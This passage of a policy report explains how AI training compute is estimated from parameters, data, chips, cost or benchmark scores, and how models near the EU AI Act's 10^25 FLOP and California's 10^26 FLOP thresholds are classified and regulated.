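| EU guidelines | 10^25 | 1 or 2 | The developer has one model; the outside company's may be a second |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | 1 or 2 | The second reasoning version qualifies; the first does only if synthetic data counts |

The EU count depends on whether the outside company knows or can estimate the base model's compute. The limit is then a third of that compute, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is far more than the company used. If it can't, the limit falls to about 0.33 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company becomes the provider of a second model with systemic risk. In California there is one frontier developer in either case.

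The 20 percent allowance that Erben and colleagues propose could also change whether the second reasoning version is above the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The developer's reinforcement learning used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 18 percent of that version's total excluding synthetic data. If the developer left out reinforcement learning, the reported figure would be 9 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold.

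## Estimating how much compute a model used

Once a developer knows which operations count, it can estimate how many it performed by multiplying the size of the model by the amount of training data, or by multiplying the number of chips by how long and how fast they ran. The two methods usually give similar results. Outsiders use the same formulas when they know the inputs, with a typical error of a few percent. Otherwise, they estimate compute from the model's cost or test scores, and the typical error grows to a factor of two or more.

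### Counting from parameters and data

For each token it reads, a language model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. This is the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters to make the prediction better. It takes about four operations per parameter, two to carry the error back through the model's layers and two to calculate the change to the parameter itself. The total is six, which gives the standard formula:

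C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens, counting a token each time it is repeated. In one example from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer trained a model on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

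6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues report a more detailed calculation that gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple formula is about 6 percent too low. The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the others in the same passage. That computation grows with the length of the passage. Most of Llama's training used passages of about 8,000 tokens, and only about 5 percent used passages of 131,000. Erben and colleagues recommend a fuller formula if developers start to train mainly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens.

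For mixture-of-experts models, which contain many groups of parameters but use only a few of them for each token, N includes only the active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion per token. Using 397 billion in the formula would overstate the compute by a factor of about 23. An error that large could put a model trained with 10^24 FLOP well above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

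The number of parameters alone is a poor indicator of training compute. The Commission's examples include a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

Differences in how operations are counted can also cause errors. Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for its database, counts them as two. Both Epoch AI and the Commission count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16 for experimental models with one-bit parameters, but they derive the lower figure from energy savings, so it is not really a count of operations.

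### Counting from chips and time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on average. OpenAI reported that it trained iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day or the equivalent. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations per second in the number format that Epoch AI assumed OpenAI had used. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, and Epoch AI assumed 30 percent utilisation:

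2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.30 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

If OpenAI had achieved 50 percent utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22. The estimate is proportional to utilisation, so a given percentage error in utilisation produces the same percentage error in the estimate. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical of large training runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent for language models.

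Assumptions about utilisation matter for models near a threshold, such as GPT-4. OpenAI reportedly trained it on about 25,000 A100 chips. If the run lasted 90 days, the chips would have performed 6.1 × 10^25 operations at full speed. The estimate falls to 3.6 × 10^25 at 60 percent utilisation, 2.1 × 10^25 at 35 percent and 1.2 × 10^25 at 20 percent. These three estimates all exceed 10^25 FLOP, but the highest is three times the lowest, and different guesses about the number of days would widen the range further.

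The Commission's own examples also depend on the utilisation rate it assumes. To help justify its threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, it estimated the training compute of an image generator with a billion parameters. The developer had reported 200,000 hours of A100 use, and the Commission assumed 50 percent utilisation, which gives slightly more than 10^23 FLOP. At 30 percent, the same model would have used about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP and fallen below the threshold.

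Peak speed can be uncertain too, since it depends on the number format. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. An outsider who assumes the wrong format will be off by about a factor of two, even if they know exactly which chips were used, how many, and for how long.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on models with enough published detail and got similar results. They cite earlier work in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs. The hardware method can also be used to check the parameter method. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is plausible for a large run.

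Epoch AI prefers to count from parameters and data because this avoids guessing utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators because developers already track their expensive chips closely and can report chip use without revealing a model's design. The two preferences are compatible, since a developer can measure utilisation, while an outsider usually has to guess it. However, when a company's chips work on several tasks at once, its records do not show which operations belonged to which task, so the hardware method suits rules that count everything better than rules that exclude particular techniques.

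### A developer's own calculation

The *Thomson* paper of August 2026 shows how a company applies the EU's hardware formula. Thomson Reuters further trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B for legal, tax and journalistic work, using Nvidia B200 chips with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second. It applied the formula to each training stage and added the results.

| Stage of training (larger model) | Chips | Days | Utilisation | FLOP |
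|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 11.8 | 85% | 2.50 × 10^23 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 64 | 0.7 | 66% | 0.05 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 208 | 2.7 | 35% | 0.38 × 10^23 |
| Scoring answers in stage 1 | 32 | 2.7 | 35% | 0.06 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 224 | 5.7 | 56% | 1.40 × 10^23 |
| Scoring answers in stage 2 | 32 | 5.7 | 56% | 0.20 × 10^23 |
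| Total | | | | 4.60 × 10^23 |

The total covers Thomson Reuters's own training and leaves out Alibaba's earlier training of Qwen3.5. Even at 100 percent utilisation, the chips could have performed only 7.1 × 10^23 operations in the time the training took, so Thomson Reuters's training was far below 10^25 FLOP. Such an upper limit is useful because it doesn't require guessing the utilisation.

The exact total is less certain. Thomson Reuters measured utilisation while training a smaller model and applied the results to the larger one. If it had assumed 30 percent throughout, the *Thomson* total would have been lower by a factor of 2.2. The measurements also varied during reinforcement learning, by 16.5 percentage points either way in the first stage and 19.3 in the second.

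The 85 percent utilisation figure for continued pre-training is the most doubtful, because it is far above the normal range for language models. It may measure how much of the time the chips were busy, which monitoring software often reports, while the formula needs the share of peak speed they achieved, which can be much lower. At 40 percent utilisation, this stage would have used 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the total would be about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

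The paper gives the parameter formula as a cross-check but reports no result from it. With 17 billion active parameters, 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP corresponds to about 2.5 trillion tokens. Thomson Reuters knows how many tokens it used in that stage, so it could easily test the 85 percent figure.

### The EU's margin of error

The Commission lets developers use any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30 percent of the reported estimate. They must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. Erben and colleagues had suggested a margin of this kind because even good records give only an approximation. The Commission allows it because developers may have to estimate compute before training is finished.

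A developer who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, slightly more than the threshold. The same is true of any honest report between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25.

A 30 percent margin is fairly generous for a company with good records. If Thomson Reuters's utilisation figures for both stages of reinforcement learning were wrong by the full measured variation in the same direction, the total would change by about 17 percent. Using the lower figure for continued pre-training would reduce the total by 29 percent, which is only just within the margin.

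An outsider would find the margin harder to meet. Someone who knew the exact number of chips and hours might guess 40 percent utilisation. If the true figure was between 30 and 50 percent, the actual compute would be within 25 percent of their estimate. If it was between 20 and 60 percent, the actual compute could differ from the estimate by up to 50 percent.

### Working back from cost

Sometimes the only public information is how much the training cost. Dividing that cost by the hourly price of a chip gives the number of chip-hours, which can be converted to compute with the hardware formula. Epoch AI used this method to estimate 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large, based on the prices of Scaleway, a French cloud provider.

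Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At Heim and Koessler's chip rental price and 40 percent utilisation, 10^25 FLOP costs about $12.5 million. If Anthropic's phrase means $20 million to $50 million, the model used between 1.6 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's main estimate is 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a wider range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. The wider range is sensible because a company that owns its chips may pay much less per hour than one that rents them.

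A larger danger is using the wrong cost. Thomson Reuters estimates that the chips for its final training run cost less than $450,000, but that the whole project, including staff, experiments and outside experts, cost about $40 million. Someone who mistook the second figure for the cost of the run would overestimate the compute by a factor of about 89. They would estimate that a run that used less than 5 × 10^23 FLOP had used 4 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold.

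### Working back from test scores

When a developer publishes neither the inputs nor the cost, Epoch AI may estimate training compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. This method, called benchmark imputation, relies on the tendency of models trained with more compute to score higher. For each of many benchmarks, Epoch AI fits a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to convert the new model's score into a compute estimate. The final estimate is the median across all the benchmarks available for that model.

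In its simplest form, the curve is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where s is the score as a fraction, x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which models score 50 percent, and k sets how steep the curve is. Solving for x gives

x = m + ln(s / (1 − s)) / k

On an invented benchmark with m = 24 and k = 2, a score of 85 percent implies 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, 90 percent implies 1.3 × 10^25 and 95 percent implies 3.0 × 10^25. A difference of five percentage points can therefore move a model's estimate across the EU threshold. The curve flattens towards the top, so the same difference in score implies a larger difference in compute at higher scores. Using the median estimate from several benchmarks limits the effect of errors in any one of them.

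Because methods have improved, newer models need less compute to reach a given score, so a curve fitted to older models would overestimate how much compute newer ones used. Epoch AI therefore fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It expected the models whose compute it was estimating, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to be even more efficient, which would make the estimates somewhat too high.

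Epoch AI measured the error with a leave-one-out test. It removed a model with known compute from the data, refitted the curves and estimated that model's compute. It also removed three Llama 3 models together, so that the estimate for one would not rely on data from the others.

| Model removed | True FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Error | Correct side of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high | Yes |
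| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low | Yes |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low | Yes |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high | No |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high | Yes |

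The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Two of the seven estimates were on the wrong side of 10^25 FLOP, putting Qwen-2.5 72B and the middle Llama 3 model above the threshold when both were below it. Five of the seven were too high. If imputation usually overestimates compute, it makes a count of models above 10^25 FLOP too large, but seven results from three model families are too few to be sure. The test also used models with known compute, most of which are open, whereas Epoch AI uses the method mainly for closed models.

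With an average error of this size, an imputed figure must be above about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the model to remain over the EU threshold after correcting for a typical overestimate. The figures are also useless for studying whether compute predicts test scores, because Epoch AI assumed that relationship to produce them. Epoch AI tells researchers in its manual to leave them out of such studies.

Imputation does not work for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which do a lot of extra computation before they answer. This raises their scores without adding to their training compute. An estimate based on a curve fitted to ordinary models would therefore be too high by an unknown amount. The score also depends on how long the tester lets the model work, so testers could get different estimates for the same model.

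Epoch AI instead considered the strength of the model that o1 and o3 probably build on and the number of chips OpenAI had, and judged that both models were probably above 10^25 FLOP. It reasoned similarly about video generators, comparing OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 with Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported compute was slightly below 10^25 FLOP. Such arguments can support a guess about whether a model is above the threshold, but they do not give a numerical estimate. Regulators care most about the leading models, and imputation is least useful for these because most of them now reason at length.

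### How Epoch AI labels its uncertainty

Epoch AI's database gives each entry one of three labels, which stand for 90 percent confidence intervals. "Confident" means that the true value is probably within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. For an estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, these ranges are:

- **Confident:** 10^25 to 9 × 10^25
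- **Likely:** 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26
- **Speculative:** about 10^24 to 9 × 10^26

Only the first range is entirely between the EU's threshold and the American states' threshold of 10^26. The other two extend beyond both.

However, the labels can overstate the uncertainty about compute, because each one describes whichever is least certain of a model's compute, number of parameters and amount of data. Epoch AI's manual uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry. People may know its compute better than its number of parameters, and a 31-fold error in compute would mean an implausibly small or large number of chips.

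### What developers disclose

American developers have not directly reported training compute in recent years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). According to the same report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the number of parameters, the amount of data or the training time for several of their most compute-intensive models. Without these figures, an outsider can't properly use either of the main estimation methods.

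Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, with nine compute estimates marked as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Epoch AI took only one figure, for Inflection-2, directly from the developer's announcement.

By August 2026, outsiders seemed no longer able to estimate, even roughly, how much compute new closed models had used. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 selected systems and found compute figures for 43, mostly estimates by Epoch AI. All 35 systems with downloadable parameters had a figure, but 19 of the 27 closed systems did not, including every closed one from 2026. The sample is not a full list of models, and Costa warns against treating the gaps as random, because whether a figure exists depends on the developer, the date and the type of release. A trend fitted to the known figures may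 therefore describe open models better than frontier ones.

Training compute is easier to estimate for open models, though their developers rarely report it properly. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents for 41 open models or groups of models, and only two met their standard for disclosing the compute used in final training. Some developers gave chip-hours or a compute budget without explaining the method or the stage of training. However, 37 of the 41 disclosed the amount of training data. Anyone who downloads a model can also find its number of parameters, so the 6ND formula usually gives a reasonable estimate for pre-training. This explains how Costa could find a figure for every open system even though few developers publish one.

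Disclosure does not reliably improve from one release to the next. Islam and Zaman compared successive models in ten families and found ten cases where a newer model no longer met a compute criterion that its predecessor had met, and six where it met one that its predecessor had not. Even OLMo, one of the most open families, received credit for reporting final training compute in its second version but not in its third, although the third gained credit for describing its hardware.

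A broader survey, *Hugging Carbon* (2026), covered 5,227 models on Hugging Face with at least 5,000 downloads each. Developers gave the training time for 3.4 percent of them and the number of chips for 7.9 percent. Many of these models are probably far too small for any threshold to matter, so the survey is better evidence of how developers in general report training details than of how frontier developers do.

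The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they publish. Stanford HAI reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in disclosure about compute. Some of the fall may come from changes to the indicators in 2025, which *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes as significant.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand unpublished information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them for breaking the rules. It has also promised to protect their trade secrets, so it may have accurate compute figures for models where public trackers have only estimates.

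## Classifying models close to the 10^25 line

A rough estimate is good enough to classify most models. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so Grok-3 would still be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP even if the estimate were 40 times too high. But for a model close to the threshold, an error of a few percent can determine whether the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk.

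### Six models just above the threshold

Six of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Developer | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | Inflection, US | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's announcement |
| Inflection-2.5 | Inflection, US | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's comparison with GPT-4, adjusted upwards |
| Mistral Large | Mistral, France | 1.1 × 10^25 | Training cost and a cloud company's chip prices |
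| Aramco Metabrain AI | Aramco, Saudi Arabia | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei, China | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |
| GLM-4 (0116) | Zhipu, China | 1.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and data |

If every estimate were 25 percent too high, the true figures would be between 8.0 × 10^24 and 9.6 × 10^24, and none of the six models would belong on the list. The Commission's 30 percent margin allows an error of that size even for developers, who have their own records.

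Inflection-2 has the most direct evidence, but it could still be on either side of the line, because a figure of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP could be rounded from anything between 0.95 and 1.05 × 10^25. A model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP would be on Epoch AI's list, which includes models with at least that much compute, but outside the AI Act's presumption, which applies only above that level.

The Mistral Large estimate depends on the hourly price Mistral paid for its chips. If that price was 10 percent higher than Epoch AI assumed, the same budget bought only 10^25 FLOP. The three estimates from parameters and data are more reliable. Huawei also compared Pangu Ultra's compute with that of other models, which provides a second check on that estimate. The simple formula was about 6 percent too low for Llama 3.1 405B, so a similar error would put these three models slightly further above the threshold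 than estimated.

### The reasoning behind Inflection-2.5

Inflection reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24, below the threshold. But because Inflection-2.5 did better than Inflection-2 on a range of benchmarks, Epoch AI assumed that the newer model had used at least as much compute as the older one, and recorded its compute as 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

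The assumption is reasonable but far from certain, because a developer can also improve a model with better data or methods. The 40 percent figure is uncertain too, because Inflection was presumably comparing its model with an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute. If Inflection's model used 10^25 FLOP and that was 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, GPT-4 used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 19 percent more than Epoch AI estimates. That is well within the hardware-based range for GPT-4 of 1.2 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Taking 40 percent of that range gives 4.8 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection's model.

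The evidence does not show whether Inflection-2.5 is above or below the threshold. The developer's own comparison implies a figure slightly below 10^25, and it probably deserves more weight than an inference from benchmark scores.

### Models just below the threshold

Epoch AI also found 22 models that it believed were below 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule out. For some, the range of plausible estimates included the threshold. Others had too little published information for an estimate, but their leaderboard rankings and their developers' resources suggested that they might be above 10^25 FLOP.

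The 22 include the video generators Kling and Seedance. Epoch AI compared them, as well as Sora and Veo 2, with Meta's Movie Gen, which is just below the threshold. It assumed that a video model released within a year of Movie Gen had probably used less compute if it performed worse. Kling and Seedance performed well enough to leave some doubt, but Epoch AI thought, based on their developers' chips and the models' performance, that they had probably used less than 10^25 FLOP. An error in Movie Gen's compute figure would therefore affect the classification of several other models.

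### Turning an estimate into a probability

A list must put each model on one side of the threshold, but an uncertain estimate only gives a probability. This can be calculated for models whose compute Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores, where the average error was a factor of 2.2. Suppose that the errors are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. The average distance from the centre of a bell curve is about 0.80 standard deviations. The natural logarithm of 2.2 is 0.79, so the standard deviation is 0.79 / 0.80, or about 0.99. The probability that a model is truly above the threshold is then

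P = Φ(ln(estimate / 10^25) / 0.99)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For an estimate of 1.6 × 10^25, the logarithm is 0.47, which is 0.47 standard deviations above the threshold, and the probability is 68 percent. For 3.6 × 10^25, it is 90 percent.

The table applies the formula to seven models on Epoch AI's list whose training compute was estimated from benchmark scores. The last column corrects for a possible bias, because the estimates in Epoch AI's own test were mostly too high, by an average factor of 1.44 on a logarithmic scale. The correction divides each estimate by 1.44 and keeps the same standard deviation.

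| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Chance of exceeding 10^25 | Chance after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | 68% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 × 10^25 | 79% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 90% | 82% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | 90% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 91% | 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 97% | 93% |
| Expected number above | | 5.8 | 5.2 |

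Without the correction, the probabilities add up to an expected 5.8 models above the threshold, while a simple count of the estimates gives seven. Whether the errors are related does not affect the expected number, but it does affect the chance that all seven models are above the threshold. That chance is about 26 percent if the errors are independent. It is 68 percent if Epoch AI's curves are wrong by the same factor for every model, because all seven are then above the threshold whenever the two lowest are.

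These probabilities depend on a standard deviation derived from only seven tests. The 2.2 also appears to be an average of the error factors. Averaging their logarithms instead gives a standard deviation of 0.85, which raises the probabilities from 68 and 90 percent to 71 and 93 percent.

The formula also uses only the benchmark scores. Epoch AI has other evidence that Claude 3 Opus used about as much compute as GPT-4, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. This evidence makes it more likely that both models are above the threshold. But small training runs are more common than large ones, so an overestimate is somewhat more likely than the formula implies.

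A full expected count would also include models with estimates below the threshold. A model estimated at 8 × 10^24 from benchmark scores has a 41 percent chance of being above the threshold, but a simple count leaves it out. Epoch AI gives no probabilities for its 22 doubtful models. They would add 2.2 to the expected count if each had a one in ten chance of being above the threshold, and 5.5 if each had a one in four chance.

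The same formula works for other estimation methods with a different standard deviation. For a model close to the threshold, the estimate's accuracy can matter as much as the estimate itself. A "confident" record in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* has a 90 percent interval of a factor of 3 either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.67. With that standard deviation, GLM-4, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would have a 61 percent chance of exceeding the threshold. With a standard deviation of only 0.1, roughly a 10 percent error, the chance would be 97 percent.

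### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, the following month. Both were close to the best models of the time. *DeepSeek fa sballare l'AI Act* (Attardi, 2025), a post to an Italian mailing list, gives V3's training compute as 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. A mailing-list post is weak evidence, but the 6ND formula gives the same result for the 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reported. If about 20 percent of R1's compute came after pre-training, as Erben and colleagues estimate, R1's total was roughly 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

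Neither V3 nor R1 is borderline in compute, since R1's true figure would have to be more than twice the estimate to reach 10^25. They are difficult to classify because their abilities suggested a much larger training run. Epoch AI's imputed estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The same error for V3 would have produced an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing it above the threshold.

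Commentators soon asked whether the EU's extra duties would apply. Attardi compared writing a fixed number of FLOP into law to legislating the speed of light. *DeepSeek*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, said it was unclear whether the systemic-risk rules would cover models such as R1, and expected this to be among the AI Office's first important decisions on interpreting the Act. In *Inside the EU's headache to designate AI models 'with systemic risk'*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that reinforcement learning and more efficient use of compute were challenging the main test before the rules took effect, and that the search for other criteria had begun.

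Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons that many models were probably above the threshold, but that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. He said that the threshold should change over time and be used alongside benchmarks and other indicators of capability, and that the AI Office could designate models based on their capabilities.

The AI Office was also watching DeepSeek closely, according to an internal document described in MLex's *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*. The office's concerns included government surveillance, military uses and misuse by criminals or other malicious actors. Monitoring a company for these reasons is different from deciding that one of its models has systemic risk. Regnier's statement described a power the AI Office had but did not commit the office to using it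 on R1.

A model's compute figure may be low because its developer learned from other companies' models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. To the extent that this is true, a Chinese model's own training compute understates the work behind its abilities. The EU's counting rules would not correct for this, because they exclude the compute used to train a teacher model.

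### Open-weight and European models in 2026

For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the 6ND formula can sometimes show whether a model is above the threshold. The largest amount of training data in the Commission's published examples is 36 trillion tokens. Training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 17 billion active parameters, on that many tokens would take about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Pre-training alone would need about 98 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. The model is therefore probably below the threshold, unless Alibaba used an exceptional amount of data or a great deal of compute on reinforcement learning and private synthetic data.

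Moonshot's Kimi K3 is harder to classify, because its performance does not show which side of the threshold it is on. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reported in July that Chinese open-weight models were gaining users abroad and causing concern in Washington. The House Homeland Security Committee described the performance of such models as near the frontier, but R1 was also near the frontier when DeepSeek released it, with less than half the compute needed to reach the threshold. K3's training compute depends on its number of active parameters and training tokens. A model with 50 billion active parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP at about 33 trillion tokens, and one with 100 billion reaches it at about 17 trillion.

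The newest European model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list is Mistral Large 2, from 2024, with estimated training compute of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI based the estimate on what it knew about the first Mistral Large, details of Mistral's chips, and the new model's benchmark scores. Even if the estimate is twice the true figure, Mistral Large 2 is still just above the threshold. European models in 2026 could still be on either side of it, because a company can replace an old model with a better one that took less compute to train.

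### How the EU settles doubtful cases

The developer is the first to classify a model, because it estimates its own compute. The European Commission expects the developer to make this estimate before the large pre-training run begins. Under the Commission's *Article 52* text, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the notification should give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it.

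A developer whose estimate is below 10^25 does not have to notify the Commission unless later training takes the total over the threshold. Two developers that used the same amount of compute could therefore differ in good faith over whether to notify, if one estimates 9.5 × 10^24 and the other 1.1 × 10^25. If a developer fails to make a required notification, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and may fine the developer.

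The developer of a model above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks. The developer has to supply evidence about the model's capabilities, which should include actual or forecast benchmark results. The European Commission also strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, size and training data. The developer can't rely on its safety measures, because the Commission regards these as ways to manage a systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none.

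The Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and how the model compares with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. Since the best models keep improving, a developer that notifies the Commission of a 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP model in late 2026 should have a much better case against the presumption than it would have had in 2023. But its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so test results slightly below those of the most advanced models are unlikely to be enough.

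The developer's duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition and continue after the developer files a rebuttal, ending only when the European Commission tells the developer that it has accepted the arguments. The Commission may take account of uncertainty in the evidence and set conditions for reassessing the model. Before rejecting the arguments, it must send the developer a draft decision and give the developer a chance to respond. Even after a successful rebuttal, the developer must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model.

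The EU can also use designation to cover a model below 10^25, such as R1. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria in an annex to the Act such as autonomy and use of tools. Because the most advanced models keep improving, the case for designating R1 on its capabilities was stronger in early 2025 than it is now.

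The extra duties start when the European Commission informs the developer of its decision. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page directs developers to file notifications and reassessment requests through EU SEND, a secure document system.

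Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade-secret protection. The list can show outsiders how the Commission has classified a model even if the developer's compute figure remains confidential.

The Commission can also test models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. The Commission acknowledges that if a developer disputes its reading of the Act, only the Court of Justice of the European Union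 can interpret the Act authoritatively.

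## How many models have crossed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI's records indicate that 36 models announced by June 2026 were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and three of those with more than 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first to pass 10^25, in March 2023, and xAI's Grok-3 was the first to pass 10^26, in February 2025. The true totals are probably larger, because the leading American developers no longer publish the details that outsiders need to estimate training compute.

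### The count by half-year

The figures up to June 2025 come from Epoch AI's hand-compiled list of 33 models, sorted by announcement date. The later figures come from Epoch AI's table of models with benchmark scores, which runs to June 2026 and includes some revised estimates.

| Period | New above 10^25 | Total above 10^25 | New above 10^26 | Total above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2023 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
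| Jul–Dec 2023 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Jan–Jun 2024 | 10 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 9 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 10 | 33 | 2 | 2 |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 3 with an estimate | 36 | 1 with an estimate | 3 |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | None with an estimate | 36 | None with an estimate | 3 |
| Jul–Dec 2026 | Not counted | 36 or more | Not counted | 3 or more |

Some of the dates are debatable. ByteDance launched Doubao-pro in May 2024 and updated it during the year, so it could go in either half (the table uses the second). OpenAI and Google announced o3 and Gemini 2.0 Pro in December 2024 but did not release them until 2025. Counting by release date would reduce the total at the end of 2024 from 23 to 21.

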